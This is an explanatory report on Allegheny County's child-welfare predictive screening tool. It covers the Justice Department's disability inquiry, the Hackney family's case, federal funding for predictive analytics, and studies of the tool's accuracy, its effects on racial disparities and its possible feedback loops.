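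HHS has a parallel rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which covers agencies that receive federal money. Since July 2024, the rule has expressly prohibited child welfare agencies from using generalizations about disability to decide that a parent cannot safely care for a child. ACF explains in a 2025 memo that an agency that regards a disabled parent as a direct threat must assess that parent individually, including how severe the risk is, how likely the harm is and whether some adjustment would reduce it. The memo does not discuss predictive models. In August 2026, HHS asked a court to strike other language in the rule about serving disabled people in their communities, according to News From The States' *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement* (2026).

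### The Justice Department's inquiry

Everything publicly known about the inquiry comes from journalists, anonymous sources, and a lawyer and relatives on the complainants' side. The Justice Department declined to comment for all three articles that describe the inquiry.

The Justice Department took its first steps in autumn 2022, a few months after AP published an investigation of possible racial bias in the tool. Two people told Ho and Burke that lawyers in the department's Civil Rights Division had cited that investigation while urging them to file formal complaints about disability. A third person described a broader conversation with the same lawyers in November. All three spoke anonymously because, they said, the department had asked them to keep the discussions confidential. Ho and Burke also learned that several people had filed complaints that fall, and obtained a copy of one that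 Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, filed in October. Frank later told the ABA Journal that the department's lawyers had contacted her before she filed it. She also filed or assisted with complaints for two other families, one involving mental health conditions and the other recovery from addiction.

In an article published on January 31, 2023, Ho and Burke wrote that the Justice Department had been "scrutinizing" the tool and that the full scope of its interest was unknown. The county said it had not heard from the department, and the developers said they were unaware of any scrutiny.

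According to Frank, the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. In March AP reported that the department was investigating whether the county's use of the algorithm discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. AP did not identify its source for this, but it cited Cynde Hackney-Fierro as saying that federal lawyers were to interview her, her son Andrew Hackney and his wife Lauren later that month. The county had earlier said that it had heard nothing, but its spokesman now declined to answer detailed questions about the inquiry, citing a policy of not commenting on legal matters.

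The ABA Journal's article, in its December 2023–January 2024 issue, appears to be the last public account with new information. As of December 2026, no finding, settlement or closure is publicly known, and the investigation may or may not still be open. Allegheny County DHS describes the tool on its website as in use and does not mention the inquiry. The Justice Department has continued to enforce Title II in foster care, and in February 2026 it announced an agreement with Alabama over the education of foster children with disabilities.

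### The Hackney family

Frank's October complaint concerned the Hackneys. Lauren Hackney has ADHD that affects her memory, and Andrew Hackney has a comprehension disorder and nerve damage from a stroke. In autumn 2021, during a shortage of baby formula, their seven-month-old daughter began refusing her bottles. The couple drove to West Virginia to look for formula, changed brands and called their pediatrician, who eventually sent them to the emergency room. The baby was dehydrated and malnourished. She recovered over several weeks in a hospital and a rehabilitation center. Her parents expected to take her home then, but the county took her into foster care, where she remained about two years later.

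The Hackneys believe that hospital staff reported them and that the tool then scored the report. County officials say such scoring is standard procedure for neglect allegations. The county has refused to disclose any score to the Hackneys, so it is unknown whether the tool affected their case. If state staff classed the report as severe neglect, the county had to investigate regardless of the score. The removal was also a later decision, made by people who are not supposed to see the score.

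Frank's account does not fit that rule. She says a caseworker told the couple that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk". This is second-hand, and the caseworker could have been guessing or using the phrase loosely. If the account is accurate, the caseworker may have known the score or label despite the county's stated rule.

Other parts of the case suggest how disability can count against parents even without software. When a social worker asked Andrew Hackney how often he fed the baby, he answered twice a day. He was counting only the times he fed her himself, and he struggled to explain that the girl's mother, grandmother and aunt fed her too. The couple also had to take IQ tests. In February 2023 their daughter was diagnosed with a disorder that can disrupt the sense of taste, and Frank said the girl had still struggled to eat in foster care. This makes it more plausible that something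 other than her parents' care caused the feeding problem.

### Federal support for predictive tools

In 2022, while Justice Department lawyers were asking about the tool, the Department of Health and Human Services funded a national study that concluded that Allegheny County's general approach could be a model for other places. Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan were among the study's authors.

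Federal support has since become more explicit. On November 13, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14359, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (2025), which directs HHS to expand states' use of predictive analytics and artificial intelligence to recruit and keep foster carers and other caregivers, match them with children, and spend federal child welfare money where it does most good. These purposes do not include deciding which hotline reports to investigate.

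The agency carrying out the order has gone further. On May 12, 2026, ACF (2026) listed among its achievements a meeting with participants from 20 states about using predictive risk models to reduce the number of children entering foster care. On May 28, ACF (2026) announced $6 million in competitive grants for state, territorial and tribal agencies to pilot predictive analytics. It described using the models to identify low-risk families whom an agency can safely divert from the system and to flag high-risk cases that need immediate attention. These uses are much closer to Allegheny County's. ACF cited promising county-level results as a reason to try the models across whole states. Agencies can use the grants to build models from local data, train staff, consult communities, set up oversight and evaluate the results. The announcement does not specifically require them to test how a model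 scores parents with disabilities.

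## How did the county and the developers answer, and what do studies of the tool's effects show?

### The county's case

The county did not respond to the ACLU team's requests for comment before the audit was published, but it has made its general case for the tool elsewhere. In a 2017 ethical review commissioned by the county, Dare and Gambrill concluded that using the tool was ethically appropriate, and that an agency also creates an ethical problem if it does not use the most accurate predictor of risk available. That argument depends on the tool's accuracy figures, and the auditors dispute what those figures mean.

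The references in Allegheny County DHS's April 2024 research summary include another paper from the same conference but not the audit. The county said it was focusing on causal analyses. The audit isn't one, but neither are the interviews and discussion groups that the summary also covers.

In the summary, the county mainly argues that screeners did worse without the tool. It says that before 2016 they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means the model's own estimate. If so, the figures show how often screeners disagreed with the model, but they don't show that the screeners were wrong.

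The county also cites a California study, led by Putnam-Hornstein, that compared a similar model with a manual checklist. Of the 7 percent of children whom the model rated riskiest, 74.9 percent entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group identified with the checklist. But Allegheny County had no checklist before 2016, so the study does not compare the model with what the county's tool replaced.

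Another part of the defense is that supervisors can override the tool, and they do. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with the default screen-in 61 percent of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. But some screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it.

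### Two evaluations from Stanford

The county contracted Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the first version of the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), they counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a screen-out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. They used an interrupted time series, a method that projects the trend from before a change and checks whether later outcomes depart from it. They had 17 months of follow-up.

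After the county introduced the tool, screen-ins appeared to become more accurate, particularly for White children, though Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the study had limited power to detect effects. Accurate screen-outs fell slightly, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a commentary on the research. The share of referrals that staff investigated had been falling, but the decline stopped when the tool was introduced. There were no large or consistent differences in outcomes between racial groups. The results were somewhat disappointing for people who had hoped for a larger gain in accuracy, but they also did not support critics' fears that the tool would widen racial disparities in investigations.

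The second evaluation, from March 2023, found that case openings fell by 20 percent on GPS referrals and by a similar proportion on CPS referrals, which staff must investigate whatever the score. Something other than the tool may therefore explain the drop. By contrast, Rittenhouse and colleagues found in their June 2023 draft that investigations of GPS referrals led to a case more often after the tool's introduction. Allegheny County DHS calls the evidence on case openings inconclusive.

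The second evaluation was more favorable on race. The county's summary reports that the Black–White gap shrank by 32 percent for screen-ins, 92 percent for families accepted for services and 100 percent for removals within 180 days. It gives no margins of error for these figures.

### Did the racial gap in investigations narrow?

The most detailed study of this question is by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Two of its authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, helped build the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. The study went through several versions, and its main estimates changed considerably.

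Its July 2026 version covers 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving White children but no Black children. The authors measured how much this gap changed after August 2016. In this difference-in-differences design, anything that affects both groups equally, such as a busier hotline, cancels out. If something else narrowed the gap at about the same time, the authors would mistake its effect for the tool's.

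They estimate that the gap fell by 3.3 points. Among referrals with the same score and similar allegations, children's ages and other features, the gap fell by 3.1 points from 6.4. The largest change was among referrals scoring 18 to 20, most of which fall under the high-risk protocol.

| Version of the study | Gap across all GPS referrals | Gap among the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | No significant change | Fell by 9.6 points (scores 19–20) |
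| June 2023 | Fell by 2.0 points | Fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points (scores 19–20) |
| July 2026 | Fell by 3.3 points | Fell from 9.2 to 3.2 points (scores 18–20) |

The first row comes from *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022). The county still relied on the 2023 figures in its April 2024 summary, describing an 83 percent reduction for the highest-risk referrals. The corresponding figure is now 65 percent, partly because it covers a broader group.

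The latest version also leaves out referrals from October 2019 onward to keep the pandemic from distorting the results. That is sensible, but it may affect the findings. In the year-by-year analysis, the overall gap dropped sharply when the county introduced the tool, then rebounded. If the rebound continued into 2020, leaving that year out would make the average effect look larger. Among the highest scores, the reduction lasted through the end of the data. The county based its April 2024 claim that the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities" mainly on the 2023 draft, whose data run through 2020. Neither version covers decisions made after that.

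The analysis of removals adds CPS referrals as a comparison group, because the tool does not affect whether staff investigate those. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, about 48 percent. This estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, so the evidence is weaker than for investigations.

Much of the narrowing in the gap seems to have come from staff investigating more White families rather than fewer Black ones. The tool mainly raised investigation rates among referrals with the highest scores, and the researchers think it disproportionately added White families at high risk of removal. The change in false negatives, which they defined as screened-out referrals involving a child who entered foster care within six months, fits this explanation. The false negative rate fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent for White children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent for Black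 children.

False positives, meaning investigations with no removal in the next six months, also fell by about 4 percent for both groups, but they rose among cases with the highest scores. The high-risk default therefore caught more cases that ended in removal, but also sent investigators to more families whose children stayed home. The authors argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile because missing severe maltreatment is very harmful and an investigation can bring a family help. Someone who considers investigations a serious harm in themselves could accept all of these figures and still disagree.

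### A randomized trial in Colorado

Before-and-after studies always leave some doubt about what else changed. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, avoided this problem by randomizing which households' scores workers could see. Vaithianathan and her colleagues built the tool, and she and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research program that includes the trial. The trial took place in a county that Allegheny County DHS identifies as Larimer County, where teams of about five make decisions.

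The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Workers looked up the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could. The overall investigation rate stayed the same, but children whose teams had access to the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

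That is the best evidence so far that such a tool can protect children, because hospital records do not depend on the agency's decisions. But it comes from a single trial, and the result was only just statistically significant. Grimon and Mills had registered the six components in advance but not the way they combined them. Several components were significant only among children referred in the first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer.

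The trial provides little evidence about race because Black children made up only 3.6 percent of the sample, or about 170 children. The differences in harm between groups roughly halved when workers had the tool, but the reductions were not statistically significant, and the researchers urge particular caution about Black children. In its summary, the county listed a 2022 draft's figure of a 56 percent reduction in the Black–White hospitalization gap without mentioning this uncertainty. The trial did find that workers with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children less often than workers without it, at rates close to those for other low-scoring children.

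The Colorado tool also differs from Allegheny County's in ways relevant to the audit. Workers saw each child's score, although the display emphasized the highest. The model did not use disability as an input, but its AUC was 0.76, similar to the published figure for V2. It was trained on about 500,000 child records from across the state, so this does not prove that Allegheny County could drop its behavioral health data without losing accuracy. High scores also did not lead to an investigation by default. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if they had made investigation mandatory, and concluded that workers free to use their own judgment probably did better.

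This finding seems to conflict with the results from Pittsburgh, where Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the reduction in disparity to the high-risk default. Both findings can be true, since Allegheny County's default is not mandatory and the two studies emphasize different outcomes. But they support conflicting conclusions about how strongly a county should steer staff toward an investigation when a score is high.

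### What workers do with a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied the use of a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. They analyzed transcripts of recorded conversations in which workers discussed 207 reports. Only some of the reports went to teams with access to the score, and those teams discussed each case before looking up the score.

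When the score matched their view, workers took it as confirmation. They dismissed middling scores as useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When an extreme score contradicted them, they usually explained it away, for example by pointing out that the model relied on a family's history and did not use the current report. The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

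The tool was new, the workers knew that researchers were recording them and, unlike in Allegheny County, a high score did not trigger a default decision. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of a score alone than about the effect of Allegheny County's high-risk label.

Pittsburgh's screeners also used their own judgment. During the tool's first year, a software fault produced some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the incorrect ones they were shown. This suggests they were reading the underlying records and noticing when a score did not fit. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the faulty scores were generally close to the correct ones, so this was a mild test of the screeners' judgment.

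Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the racial gap in decisions would have been larger if staff had simply followed the tool. GroupLens, a research lab, credited the workers in the title of its account of the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The Associated Press used the same research in an article about the tool's potential to harden disparities. Both readings are possible, because if workers had to correct for the tool, then they helped and the tool on its own would have done harm. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant to run the tool without staff. The comparison is still useful for judging the defaults, which move decisions closer to those the tool would produce on its own.

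Screeners need some idea of what a score means to override it sensibly. Some screeners in Pittsburgh reran the model with slightly altered information to work out how it calculated scores. In both Colorado counties, workers talked about the score from 1 to 20 and ignored the probability displayed with it. In Larimer County, a score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of removal, and even the highest score, 20, meant only a 48 percent chance.

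That gives some support to Samant and colleagues, whose essay in the magazine *Logic(s)* criticizes the tool for an "overestimation of utility and risk". The criticism about risk is plausible, at least as a criticism of presentation, because a label such as "high risk" can suggest that removal is likely, but most families who received that label in the developers' test data had no removal. The criticism about utility is harder to sustain after the Larimer County trial, though that trial tested a different tool with no default. In its 2024 summary, Allegheny County DHS said it planned to train new screeners in how the model works and to improve how it presents scores, possibly by showing separate scores for different outcomes.

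### Can the audit and these studies both be right?

The county and the auditors can both be right because they make different comparisons. The studies of the tool's effects compare decisions made with it to decisions made without it, while the auditors compared it with other ways of building it. Suppose the racial gap in investigations is 11 points without any tool, 8 points with the current one and 6 points with one that scores children separately and ignores old jail records. The county could then truthfully say that its tool reduced the gap, even though the tool's design keeps the gap wider than necessary, as the auditors could point out.

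The 11 and the 8 in this example are close to the estimates by Rittenhouse and colleagues, but the 6 is invented. Nobody has used two designs of the Allegheny tool side by side, so the audit's alternatives remain calculations on old records. Screeners might respond differently to a redesigned display, so the benefit could be larger or smaller than calculated.

The auditors' 13-point gap and Rittenhouse and colleagues' 10.9-point gap should not be subtracted from each other either, because they measure different things. The auditors compared high-risk labels on referrals that staff had already investigated, and they counted a household as Black if anyone on the referral was. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared actual decisions on all GPS referrals and looked only at the children's race.

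### Does the tool help produce its own evidence?

The auditors worry about a feedback loop in which the tool prompts investigations that lead to removals, and those removals then make the tool seem accurate. The same concern applies to studies of the tool's effects.

The effect is easy to reproduce with a useless score. Imagine families in identical circumstances, each with a 20 percent chance of losing a child if the county investigates and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. If $s$ is the share that the county investigates, the removal rate is

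$$0.20s + 0.02(1-s)$$

A score can seem to predict removal even if it is assigned at random, provided staff investigate more of the families with high scores. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 percent of investigated families and 2 percent of other families have a child removed. If staff investigate 70 percent of families with high scores and 40 percent of the rest, the removal rates will be 14.6 and 9.2 percent.

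The county answers that investigators and caseworkers never see the score. A "high risk" label could otherwise influence how an investigator interprets an untidy kitchen. In a randomized trial reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score along with the usual case records for 4,752 child referrals. Foster care placements rose among the children with the highest predicted risk. Later maltreatment reports fell, so the additional placements may have protected children, but the trial shows that a score can change the outcome it predicts.

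The county's answer, hiding the score from investigators, deals with only part of the objection. It keeps the 20 percent in the example from rising, but it doesn't change $s$, the share of families who are investigated. The purpose of the high-risk protocol is to raise $s$ for families with high scores.

How much damage remains depends on how the data are used. The loop could not have distorted V2's training records, which predate the tool, though screeners' earlier habits could have. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure of missed cases assumes that agencies remove only children who have actually been maltreated, but they argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often removals are mistaken, so changes over time are still informative. This is reasonable when comparing 2015 with 2018, but it doesn't help answer the auditors' question of whether the county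 removes Black children more readily than others in the same danger, because a constant bias would be present in both years.

Studies can avoid this problem by using outcomes that the agency does not control, as the Larimer County trial did. In *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025) used such outcomes to compare children just above and just below the threshold for a default investigation, which the 2026 article identifies as the threshold for the high-risk protocol. These children should be nearly alike, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the default. In the two months after the referral, those just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care. The researchers attribute the improvement to the investigation itself rather than to removal. Some of the extra care may be checkups that investigators arranged,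 but that would not explain the drop in injuries.

This is good evidence in the county's favor that investigating families near the threshold can help children, whether or not removal is a good target for prediction. The same study found that an investigation made a parent more likely to go to jail. Months in jail are one of the model's inputs, so a family investigated because of its score may score higher the next time someone calls the hotline about it.
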